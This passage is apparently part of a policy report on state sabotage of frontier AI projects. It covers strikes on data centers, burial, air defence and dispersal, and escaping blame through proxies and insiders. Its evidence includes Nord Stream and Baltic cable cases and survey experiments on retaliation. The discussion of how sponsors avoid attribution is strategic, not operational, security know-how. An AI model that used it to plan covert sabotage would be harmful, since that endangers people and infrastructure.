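A state could also bring the weapons in secretly. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at bases as far away as Siberia, using small drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine said the operation took 18 months to prepare. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest data center at the end of that time would be about six times as powerful as the largest at the start, so the attacker might have to choose the target before it was built.

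American data centers abroad are more exposed because a strike on them would not hit American soil. Iran has already carried out several strikes on American companies' data centers in the Gulf. The Modern War Institute finds it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, where American and Chinese firms have built many data centers, but thinks China could press the Malaysian government to deny American firms access. It also suggests that Chinese forces might want to capture AI data centers in Taiwan intact.

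CSIS proposes that the United States declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. This would extend protection to data center campuses abroad and give the United States a stated response to attacks on AI assets, which Gekker and colleagues found it lacked. But it would commit the United States to respond to many lesser attacks. CSIS wants "decisive force" the first time someone tests the policy, so an attack by a few drones on a data center abroad could draw the United States into a war.

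### Burial, air defence and dispersal

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a project can't easily escape the threat by going underground, because building a data center there takes three to five times as long. If a surface campus takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest sites doubles much faster than once a year. Even at one doubling a year, the largest surface campuses would become 16 times as powerful in the four extra years that the quickest buried campus needed. A project that buried its main campus would therefore be safer from bombs but probably lose the race.

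A buried data center still has to get rid of its heat and usually draws its power from above ground, which leaves some of its equipment exposed. Depth doesn't guarantee protection either, since American bombers damaged Fordow deep inside its mountain. Companies already run data centers in old mines and bunkers, and the UAE is considering putting its most sensitive military data inside mountains, but a facility that stores data is much easier to bury than one that trains frontier models.

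Air defence is quicker to install but lets some weapons through. If defenders stop each incoming weapon with probability *q*, and each result is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons gets through is 1 − *qⁿ*:

| Share of weapons stopped | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 50 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |

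Even very good defences would probably let some weapons through in a large attack on a campus. If they stopped 90%, an average of five weapons out of 50 would get through. They would still reduce the damage and force the attacker to send more weapons, which makes an attack harder to pass off as a limited warning. But interceptors are scarce in wartime. The UAE has advanced American missile defences, and Iran's drones still reached two Amazon sites there.

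Dispersal means spreading the work over many sites so that no single strike is decisive. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their results constantly, which used to keep large runs in one place, but that constraint has loosened. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers, and in the same year researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. In small experiments it cut communication about 500-fold. A project that used such methods would need long fiber links and guards at every site, and it would lose some efficiency.

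How far apart the sites have to be depends on the attacker. Amazon's availability zones were far enough apart to cope with a fire, but all were within range of the same drones. Yandex's three sites were in different regions of Russia, and Ukraine reached all of them within four nights. A project in a large country could put its sites much farther apart. That would not help much against an enemy with intercontinental missiles, except by forcing it to attack many places at once, which a leader might hesitate to order.

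### What survives a strike

A project that kept copies of its model elsewhere would lose only the hardware in a strike. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Engineers could also resume an interrupted training run at another site from its latest saved copy. If spies or criminals had already stolen the weights, the attacker would have to worry about their copies too.

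Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A strike after training would therefore leave the project with a working model and probably enough chips to use it, though perhaps not on a large scale. To prevent the model from existing, the attacker would have to strike earlier, when it was less certain that the model would be dangerous.

Rapid growth also limits the delay an attack can cause. Suppose a project's total computing power doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest single site. The project would then plan to add as much computing power in the next seven months as it has now. If an attacker destroyed all its current computing power, but the new chips still arrived on time and the project had somewhere to install them, it would return to its present level in seven months. Losing 30% would set it back by less than three months. To cause the six-month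 delay that Delaney counts as success, the attacker would have to destroy about four-fifths.

These figures are too low if the attacker also hits the next sites, as Ukraine did with Sberbank's, or the factories that supply the chips. They are also too low if the attacker keeps bombing, though that would be a war rather than a single act of sabotage.

### Osirak and the risk of spurring a project on

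A strike can also strengthen the victim's determination. In *Revisiting Osirak* (International Security, 2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme before the bombing of the Osirak reactor. Its scientists had been drifting, without consistent political support, towards the ability to build a bomb, and the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme.

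The bombing had some of the effect Israel wanted. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was badly run. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. It took the Gulf War of 1991 and years of inspections to end the programme.

Leading American AI companies have less room to speed up than Iraq did, since they already spend as much on computing as they can raise. A strike might instead bring in the government, which could pay for defences and take over the work. China may be closer to Iraq's position in 1981. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that Beijing is giving higher priority to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, but that AGI is not the central goal there that it is in Silicon Valley. An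 American strike could make AGI a central goal for Beijing too.

### What would make a preventive attack likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have studied when a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining power through AI. Their research for RAND rests on four variables, as summarised by Clark, in *Import AI 430*:

1. How the state expects the balance of power to shift.
2. How well different ways of stopping the rival would work.
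3. What each of those ways would cost.
4. Whether the state thinks that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

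Hardened software would mainly affect the second variable, by making hacking less effective. A state that doubted AGI's importance, or feared nuclear retaliation, would still have no good reason to attack.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It considered a preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the state that is behind threatens the leader. One possible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know the technology worked and might believe it could limit the retaliation, while a state that was behind would be risking nuclear war on the basis of a forecast.

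Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that leaders who are convinced of how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider an attack. He therefore does not think the case for informing governments about AI's potential is conclusive, although most people would want them to understand it.

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attack would achieve less, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some hardening as an escalation. Dispersal would alarm a rival less than a huge bunker, because companies have commercial reasons to build in many places. A project could therefore get much of the benefit by spreading out before anyone felt threatened.

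The CNAS report recommends that US officials hold a scenario exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. "Intervene" covers many things short of force, and governments rehearse many actions that they hope never to take. None of the report's nine recommendations calls for bombing, though remarks about bombing were reported from an event.

An exercise of this kind would have to address timing. CNAS allows that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders noticing, in which case there would be no obvious last moment to strike. It therefore wants the United States to get better at tracking how close a project is to AGI. It also doubts that AGI would automatically make the United States or China dominant, since the owner would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If that takes years, the other side could copy the technology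 instead of bombing data centers, and CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer it if China gets it first.

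## Attribution: whether physical sabotage is easier to trace

The fourth premise is that the methods left to a saboteur after software is hardened are easier to trace than hacking. The usual reason, given by former US deputy defence secretary William Lynn and quoted in *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), is that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, 2023) likewise treats blaming a state for a military attack as established practice and blaming one for a cyber operation as more complex. But missile strikes are the easiest physical attacks to trace, and a state that wanted to avoid a war would rather bribe an engineer or hire an arsonist.

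Attributing an attack means answering four questions:

1. **Was it an attack at all?** Data centers catch fire and training runs fail without anyone's help.
2. **Who carried it out?** This is the person who lit the fire or changed the code.
3. **Who ordered it?** That person may have acted alone, for a gang or for a state.
4. **Will a government say so?** Officials may know the answer and keep it to themselves.

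People who study hacking often skip the question of whether an incident was deliberate. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that attribution usually becomes a concern only after someone has decided that it was.

A sponsor escapes public blame if the victim fails to answer even one of the four questions. If the victim has an 80% chance of answering each question once it has answered the previous ones, its chance of answering all four is only 41%.

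### How well investigators trace hackers

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of degree, although it is commonly seen as either succeeding or failing. Investigators first establish how the intruders got in, then what sort of operation it was, and finally who was behind it and why. They can use log files to answer the technical questions, but the logs contain little evidence of motive, so the conclusions become less certain as they become more political.

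How far investigators get depends partly on the damage, since a company may ignore a harmless intrusion but a government will put its best people on a serious one. Rid and Buchanan say attribution is limited by the investigators' skills and resources, the time available, and the attackers' skill. Even good attackers make mistakes, and a single mistake can expose an operation. A complicated attack also narrows the list of suspects. Whoever built Stuxnet had to test it on centrifuges like Iran's, which very few governments could get.

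Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) uses a formal model to explain why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones. The victim of a serious attack will work harder to find and punish the culprit, so attackers have more to fear. Few targets are more valuable than a frontier AI project, so someone who hacked one would face a much more determined investigation than most hackers do. Egloff adds in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that governments have become better at attribution and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have attributed much of the significant activity.

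Governments vary in how openly they attribute cyberattacks. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting the two. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers by name for hacking American organisations, though it published little of its forensic evidence.

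AI could make hackers easier or harder to trace. If only two or three agencies could still break into a hardened project, the list of suspects would be short. But investigators often recognise a group by the tools and servers it reuses, and that will become less useful if many groups run the same free AI agents. Investigators might then be able to identify the program but not who used it.

The time an investigation takes could be a bigger problem than a lack of evidence. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation. If one AI project leads another by only months, an attribution that takes two years, as it did for Stuxnet, may come after the race is over.

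### What physical sabotage leaves behind

A hacker can work from an office in their own country, but someone who burns a substation has to go there. They may cross a border, hire a van and walk past cameras, and they usually leave forensic evidence. Police who catch them can search their phone, trace the payments and offer a shorter sentence in return for the names of others involved.

Physical evidence is most useful for deciding whether there was an attack. Suppose that one failure in 1,000 at an AI project is sabotage, and that investigators find a clue 50 times as likely after sabotage as after an ordinary failure. That clue raises the chance of sabotage to only about 5%. If they instead find traces of military explosive, which might be 100,000 times as likely after an attack, the chance rises to 99%. Someone who quietly spoils a training run leaves weaker clues, like the first.

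Sabotage can take weeks to trace. In early 2000, pumps in a new sewage system in Maroochy, Queensland, kept failing, and engineers at first suspected ordinary faults. In fact, a man who had worked for the contractor that installed the system had been sending it false radio commands for weeks, releasing hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage. Rid and Buchanan include Maroochy among the few known cases in which someone sabotaged an industrial control system, and find that insiders are the most common cause.

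Catching the culprit may not reveal the sponsor. Suspects can tell the police only what they know, and most of the arsonists Russia hired had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes states hiding their part in cyberattacks in a similar way, by delegating the work to people outside government. Intermediaries therefore protect a sponsor in much the same way in both kinds of attack.

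### Nord Stream

On September 26, 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four lines of Nord Stream 1 and 2, gas pipelines that run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Seismic recordings and inspections of the seabed soon showed that it was an attack.

The culprit was much less obvious. According to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026), several Western countries initially blamed Russia, while Russia blamed American and British intelligence. In February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh blamed US Navy divers, relying on one unnamed source. A year later Sweden closed its investigation for lack of jurisdiction. Denmark concluded that the explosions were deliberate but closed its investigation because it lacked sufficient grounds for a criminal case. In 2025 the German parliament's research service wrote that nobody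 had proved any of the theories (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025).

German investigators continued their inquiry, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, set out their evidence in December 2025 when it refused to release the main suspect, Serhii Kuznietsov. BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025) describes seven people on a rented yacht, the Andromeda: a skipper, an explosives expert, four divers and a coordinator. The court thought it very likely that they had fixed four bombs of at least 14 kilograms each to the pipelines at a depth of 70 to 80 metres.

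The crew had tried hard to hide. They used a middleman to rent the yacht, insisted on one without the usual tracking transmitter and kept no logbook. When Polish border guards checked them in port, they showed forged Bulgarian identity cards. But they also left a lot behind:

- Witnesses saw diving equipment come off the yacht when it returned. Nobody ever asked for the deposit back.
- In January 2023 investigators found traces of two military explosives below deck, the same two that they had found on metal from the pipelines. Nobody had rented the yacht in between.
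- A driver took several of the crew to Ukraine. At the border, one of them showed a Ukrainian passport in a false name, and the Polish authorities kept the photograph.
- An expert matched that photograph to the one in Kuznietsov's genuine passport, which he had used at other borders.

Almost none of this evidence would exist if the attackers had hacked the pipelines' controls. Even some of their precautions helped investigators, because objecting to a safety device and abandoning a deposit are unusual for ordinary tourists.

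The evidence on who ordered the attack is weaker. The court considered it highly likely that a foreign state had done so, but it inferred this from the military explosives, the quality of the false documents, the skill required and the obvious political aim, not from a record of an order or a payment. The Insider's *German court says Ukraine was responsible for sabotage of Nord Stream pipelines*, citing Der Spiegel, takes the court to mean Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026), a German broadcaster that read the later indictment reported that Ukrainian state agencies had commissioned the attack, but did not specify which. President Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved, and Kuznietsov's lawyers say he was in Ukraine when it happened.

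The lawyers had an interest in attributing the attack to a state, because people who act on behalf of a foreign government normally have immunity from prosecution abroad. They argued that it had obviously been a state operation, while denying that their client took part. The court agreed that a state was responsible but ruled that immunity does not cover covert violence that violates another country's sovereignty. It also rejected the argument that Ukraine could lawfully attack the pipelines because they earned money for Russia's war. A defendant's arguments may therefore help identify the sponsor, but they can't be counted as independent evidence.

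Other European courts disagreed about whether to hand over the suspects. *Extradition for Nord Stream Pipeline Blast* (Wahl, 2026) compares the rulings. Italy's Supreme Court overturned the first decision to hand over Kuznietsov because of procedural problems, then upheld a second, and he arrived in Germany in November 2025. A Warsaw court refused to hand over another suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlov. It held that the attack would have been part of a just defensive war, and that Germany had no jurisdiction over it. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was not in his country's interest to extradite him.

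Zhuravlov later travelled to Croatia, where police arrested him in August 2026. A court in Pula approved his extradition, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Hrvatski sud odobrio ekstradiciju u slučaju sabotaže na gasovodu Sjeverni tok*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Croatian court cancels extradition of Ukrainian Zhuravlov* (2026) reports that, according to his law firm, a higher court cancelled the approval on November 23. That decision may not be final.

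Kuznietsov's trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026, just over four years after the explosions. He is the first person to stand trial for them, according to AFP's *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026). In *Следствие подвели*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Boikov and Kostina (2026) expect hearings to continue until June 2027. The court has set no date for a verdict.

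The German government declines to comment while the case is before the courts. It also has a political reason to stay quiet. Clemens Fischer, an international law expert whom Meduza cites, thinks Germany would find it very difficult to keep supporting Ukraine unconditionally if the court found the Ukrainian government responsible.

### Anchors in the Baltic

Since Nord Stream, ships' anchors have damaged several pipelines and cables in the Baltic. Investigators have usually found the ship within days or weeks. They have had much more trouble showing that anyone dropped the anchor on purpose, because such accidents are common. The world's undersea cables have roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, and fishing and anchors cause most of them.

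In October 2023 the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia ruptured. Finnish investigators followed a drag mark along the seabed to a six-tonne anchor and linked it to the Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship that had passed over the pipeline around the time of the rupture. The ship had sailed on before they could question the crew. China later told Finland and Estonia that the ship had caused the damage by accident in a storm. Some Estonian officials doubted that a crew could drag an anchor so far without noticing. In May 2025 prosecutors in Hong Kong, where the ship was registered, charged the captain with criminal damage.

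In November 2024 two Baltic telecoms cables failed within about a day of each other, and suspicion fell on a Chinese bulk carrier, the Yi Peng 3. It waited in international waters for a month while diplomats negotiated. China eventually let Swedish accident investigators aboard, but not the Swedish prosecutor. The investigators reported in April 2025 that they couldn't tell whether the crew had acted deliberately.

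Finland acted quickly when the Estlink 2 power cable to Estonia and four telecoms cables failed on Christmas Day 2024. Its police boarded the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil. The ship had dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers and put the repair costs at €60 million at least. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case. It found that prosecutors had not proved intent, and that any negligence outside Finland's territorial waters was a matter for the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries. Prosecutors appealed.

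In January 2025 a cable between Latvia and Sweden broke. Swedish prosecutors seized another ship, the Vezhen, and released it about a week later after concluding that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the break. On December 31, 2025, Finnish police seized the cargo ship Fitburg on suspicion of cutting a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn. They let it leave in January while they continued to investigate.

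The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials were coming to see the recent incidents as accidents, although so many in a little over two years look suspicious. Sanctions on Russian oil have filled the Baltic with old, badly maintained tankers, which would increase the number of accidents even if nobody had ordered an attack. A saboteur could also take advantage of this, because one ship dragging its anchor deliberately would be very hard to distinguish from several doing so by accident.

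### Four ways to escape blame

These cases went unresolved for different reasons, and some of the reasons would protect a saboteur of an AI project better than others:

| Obstacle | Where it arose | Would it protect a saboteur of an AI project? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The German court had to infer who sponsored the Nord Stream crew | Often, if the sponsor works through intermediaries |
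| Lack of jurisdiction | The Finnish court would not try the officers of the Eagle S for negligence | Rarely, since most targets are on the victim's own soil, though suspects may flee abroad |
| Possible accident | Swedish investigators could not explain what the Yi Peng 3 did | Often for a failed training run, rarely for a bomb |
| Unwillingness to accuse | Germany depends on good relations with Ukraine | Sometimes, if an accusation would create pressure to retaliate |

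Germany is reluctant to accuse Ukraine because the two countries are close partners. The United States and China would have less reason to protect each other, but each might still prefer silence to a crisis. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese researchers, found that disagreements over public accusations of hacking were increasingly harming US-China relations. An accused government can also demand proof, which may reveal how the accuser spies on it.

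Holding a state legally responsible is harder still. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* separates the technical problem of finding the attacker from the legal question of when a state is responsible for what the attacker did. A state is generally responsible for the actions of private individuals only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government could therefore be sure that a foreign intelligence service had encouraged an arsonist and still be unable to show that the foreign state was legally responsible.

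### Implausible deniability

Fear of exposure won't deter every sponsor. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that covert action has rarely been as secret as "plausible deniability" suggests. Outsiders often know who is responsible, and the sponsor denies it anyway. In 2014, for example, Russia denied that the soldiers without insignia occupying Crimea were its own.

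Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability, and think it can help the sponsor. An attack can intimidate a rival and show determination when everyone suspects who sponsored it. Because the sponsor has admitted nothing, the victim can't respond as though the sponsor had declared war, and allies who would rather stay out have an excuse to.

A state that sabotaged an AI project as a warning might want its rival to guess who did it, while a state that only wanted to slow the project would prefer the rival to suspect nothing. Better attribution would deter the state trying to stay hidden more than the one sending a warning, unless the victim was prepared to punish an attack that no state had admitted. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers may stop fearing getting caught if there are no consequences.

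### Does the victim need to know who did it?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the saboteur's identity doesn't matter for MAIM, because the project stops working either way. But they also treat early attacks as a message that the rival has crossed a line. That message fails if the rival thinks its training run crashed by itself. It is also much weaker if the rival knows about the attack but can't tell whether China, Russia or a disgruntled employee was responsible. The attacking state could solve this by making a demand, but that would partly reveal its identity and so reduce its deniability.

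To retaliate, a defender has to identify the attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a defender that has several possible attackers, sees only unreliable evidence, and wants to punish only the guilty one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes the obvious suspect, so the others look less suspicious and become more aggressive too.

Suppose that out of every ten attempts to sabotage American AI projects, China makes six, Russia three and other countries one. If the evidence from an attack doesn't point to any one country, there is a 30% chance that Russia did it. If China doubles its attempts, that chance falls to 19%. Russia could then attack more often and let China take the blame. A victim that waits for near-certainty will seldom punish anyone.

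Edwards (2017) uses another model to ask when a victim should tolerate an attack, and when an accident or a third party could start a conflict between two states that would otherwise stay at peace. Both dangers seem real for AI projects, because their equipment fails often and a third country could gain by setting the United States and China against each other.

Misjudging a rival's progress could make this worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might mistake a rival's ordinary activity, such as buying chips for a cloud service, for a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage. The victim would not know what it had done to provoke an attack, so it would find it unusually hard to guess the motive, which is often the best clue to a sponsor.

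### Which channels are easier to trace than hacking

The table compares the five channels on the assumption that the sponsor is competent and the victim investigates seriously:

| Channel | Was it an attack? | Who carried it out? | Who ordered it? | Will a government say so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Clear if systems go down, unclear if someone quietly alters a training run | Usually clear in time, because intruders reuse tools and make mistakes | Often clear, because few states could break into a well-defended project | Sometimes, since proof may reveal how the victim spies |
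| Insider | Often unclear, because sabotage looks like an error | Fairly clear once someone suspects sabotage, because few people had access | Often unclear, because the insider may have had a private motive | Sometimes, since a trial makes the insider public but may not reveal a sponsor |
| Hardware | Unclear until someone finds the alteration, because equipment also fails by itself | Unclear, because many companies handled the equipment | Sometimes clear, because few states have the skill and the access | Sometimes, though an accusation also tells customers that the equipment is unsafe |
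| Proxy | Usually clear, because fires and bombs leave residue | Often clear, because of cameras, phones and border records | Often suspected but hard to prove, because intermediaries give the orders | Often, as European governments have accused Russia |
| Military strike | Clear, because weapons leave wreckage | Usually clear, from radar and debris | Usually clear, because armed forces follow orders | Almost always, and the attacker may announce it first |

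The premise that physical sabotage is easier to trace holds best for military strikes. Iran and Russia both claimed attacks on data centers in 2026. But a strike can still leave some doubt about who was responsible. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. A state could try to create similar doubt about a strike on a data center by letting an ally fire the weapons, although few allies could reach Texas or Inner Mongolia.

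Police are more likely to catch a proxy who commits arson than a hacker who never leaves home, but the arsonist may know less about the sponsor than the hacker's tools would reveal. European governments have often blamed Russia for sabotage without a complete chain of evidence, partly because Russia was already at war with Ukraine and had an obvious motive. The sponsor of a single fire at an AI campus in peacetime would be harder to name.

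Tampered hardware that fails quietly is probably not easier to trace than a cyberattack. When Hezbollah's pagers exploded, the sabotage was obvious, and Hezbollah blamed Israel at once. But a batch of power supplies that wore out early would give investigators much less evidence than a network intrusion, which leaves logs.

Insiders are easier to identify than hackers once a project knows it has a saboteur, but it may never find out. It is therefore doubtful that insider sabotage, which a state blocked from hacking would probably try first, is easier to trace. The earlier model of an attacker's choice assumed that the victim would blame the sponsor 40% of the time for an insider and 30% of the time for a hacker. If the figure for a careful insider were only 10%, using one would be worth 22 instead of 13 to a state that valued stopping its rival at 100. Hardening the network would then push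 that state towards a method that is harder to trace than hacking.

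## Escalation: whether physical sabotage provokes a stronger response

The fifth premise is that the physical methods left to a saboteur are more escalatory than hacking. Forrest Morgan and colleagues, quoted in slides from the Hoover Institution (2020), define escalation as "an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict" that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant.

A severe attack doesn't always draw a strong response. A government might respond to a billion-dollar fire by only expelling three diplomats. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* ranks acts by severity, but the fifth premise is about the response.

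### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis set out both sides of the debate in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). Pessimists pointed out that hackers had disrupted hospitals, power grids and elections, and that states were getting closer to causing deaths and major destruction in peacetime. Optimists replied that no state had ever responded to a cyberattack with armed force. The nearest exception is Israel's May 2019 bombing of a Gaza building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend.

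One explanation for this restraint is a firebreak, a widely recognised line between kinds of force that states hesitate to cross. On this view, people treat hacking as a lesser kind of force no matter how much damage it does, so they are reluctant to respond to it with bombs.

The other explanation is that cyberattacks have done too little harm to be worth a war. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (International Security, 2021) that hackers who increase speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. Russian hackers spent many months preparing to cut the power in western Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within about six hours. Russia's NotPetya malware did far more damage in 2017, but it spread out of control and hit Russian companies too.

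Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan add in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down, and that states are reluctant to waste access they could use for spying. They make an exception for hacking that threatens nuclear command systems, because such hacking could start a war by accident.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. Suppose hackers shut off the cooling at a frontier campus and ruin $10 billion worth of chips. If there is a firebreak, the victim will respond less forcefully than it would to a bomb that did the same damage. If past cyberattacks were just too weak to provoke a forceful response, the victim will respond to both in the same way, and twenty years of restraint are a poor guide to how it would act. Farrell and Glaser argue in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* that US policy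 is implicitly based on the view that an attack's effects are what count.

The fifth premise is much stronger if there is a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. If only the amount of damage matters, a state that replaces hacking with arson makes a clash more likely only if the arson does more damage.

### Experiments that hold the damage constant

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested for a firebreak by describing an attack on an American power plant to almost 1,100 Americans. Slides published by NSI (2018) show the nine versions of the story. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. In an article for Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider gave the results for attacks that killed thousands:

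| How the attackers killed thousands of people | Share who supported air strikes in response |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Americans surveyed were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that killed as many people, which is consistent with a firebreak between the two. But the firebreak is weak, since two in five still wanted air strikes after a cyberattack. It could be even weaker than it looks, because if about 120 people read each version, the true gap between cyber and conventional attacks could plausibly be anything from 1 to 25 percentage points.

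Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may not have been able to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, or may have found hacking less frightening than bombs. Respondents may also have doubted that anyone could identify the hackers. If that doubt was the reason, the firebreak would weaken as investigators got better at identifying them.

The amount of damage also affects how much retaliation people support. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but support harsher retaliation as the economic damage and deaths increase. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, respondents thought that billions of dollars in damage justified the same retaliation as several deaths. This matters for AI projects because an attack on a data center could easily cost billions without killing anyone.

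Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion. They separately varied the means of attack, the damage, how certain the government was about who did it, and how long it took to find out. They found no evidence that the amount of damage affected support for retaliation, though support was high throughout, which may have left little room for it to rise. Covertness had the largest effect. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when attribution was slow or uncertain, including after physical attacks.

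In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), the 2,025 American respondents were less willing to retaliate when attribution was less certain, though this effect depended partly on whom they suspected.

If covertness matters more than the means of attack, the fifth premise should distinguish attacks by how covert they are, rather than by their means. An insider who secretly spoils a training run should provoke no more retaliation than a hacker who does the same, and possibly less than a hacker who openly shuts the project down.

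### When the attacker can deny it

In the most detailed recent experiment, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 West Point cadets how the United States should respond to an attack in Somalia with four American and eight Somali casualties. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. Cadets could choose physical force, a cyberattack or sanctions against either the insurgents or a state, or they could only denounce the attack or do nothing.

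Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it crossed a threshold that the attacker had not, for example by using weapons in response to hacking or by attacking the state behind a proxy. By this measure, 40.7% of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5% after an armed attack.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured escalation. A cadet who read about an armed attack by Iran's army couldn't escalate, because the strongest response on the list was an armed attack on Iran. The researchers checked for this by comparing the answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iran's proxies, 54% of cadets escalated, whereas 43% would have if they had picked at random. The tendency to escalate after deniable attacks is real, but much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

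The strength of the response the cadets wanted is more informative about the fifth premise. A third of those who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer it with physical force, so the firebreak did not stop them. The attacker's identity made more difference than whether the attack was a hack. When the attacker was Iran's army, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran. When it was a group that Iran sponsored, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. After allowing for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions, using a sponsored proxy cut support for a physical attack on a state by about 21 percentage points, and using hacking cut it by about eight.

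If leaders thought like these cadets, a state could be safer hiring an arsonist to attack a project than openly hacking it. But the cadets had the option of bombing the insurgents instead of Iran. A government whose data center burns down has no similar military target if the arsonist is in its own country. It might arrest the arsonist and still want to punish the state that hired them.

Denials have had mixed results in other experiments. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (2023) describes one in which 854 Americans read about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland. Whether Russia denied or claimed responsibility made no significant difference to their support for an air strike or war. In later experiments about an attack on oil tankers, a denial by Iran cut Americans' support for an air strike by 22%. The denial's effect on their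 overall desire for escalation shrank by more than three-quarters when they also saw overwhelming evidence against Iran.

Uncertainty about who is responsible doesn't always calm people. Political Violence at a Glance cites the American battleship Maine, which blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. Nobody knew whether Spain was responsible, but "Remember the Maine" became a rallying cry for war. A study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover in the 1970s concluded that the explosion was probably an accident. A government could similarly mistake an accident at an AI project for sabotage.

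### From survey respondents to leaders

Surveys can show how much pressure voters might put on a government. But respondents have no secret intelligence and won't suffer the enemy's retaliation. Most surveys also covered only Americans. Cadets know more about military matters, but junior officers don't decide whether to attack another country. None of these experiments involved an AI project.

Voters also have to notice an attack before they can demand a response. A fire at a large data center would be much harder to miss than the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into American government agencies through a software company. In a survey after the hack, only 48% of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

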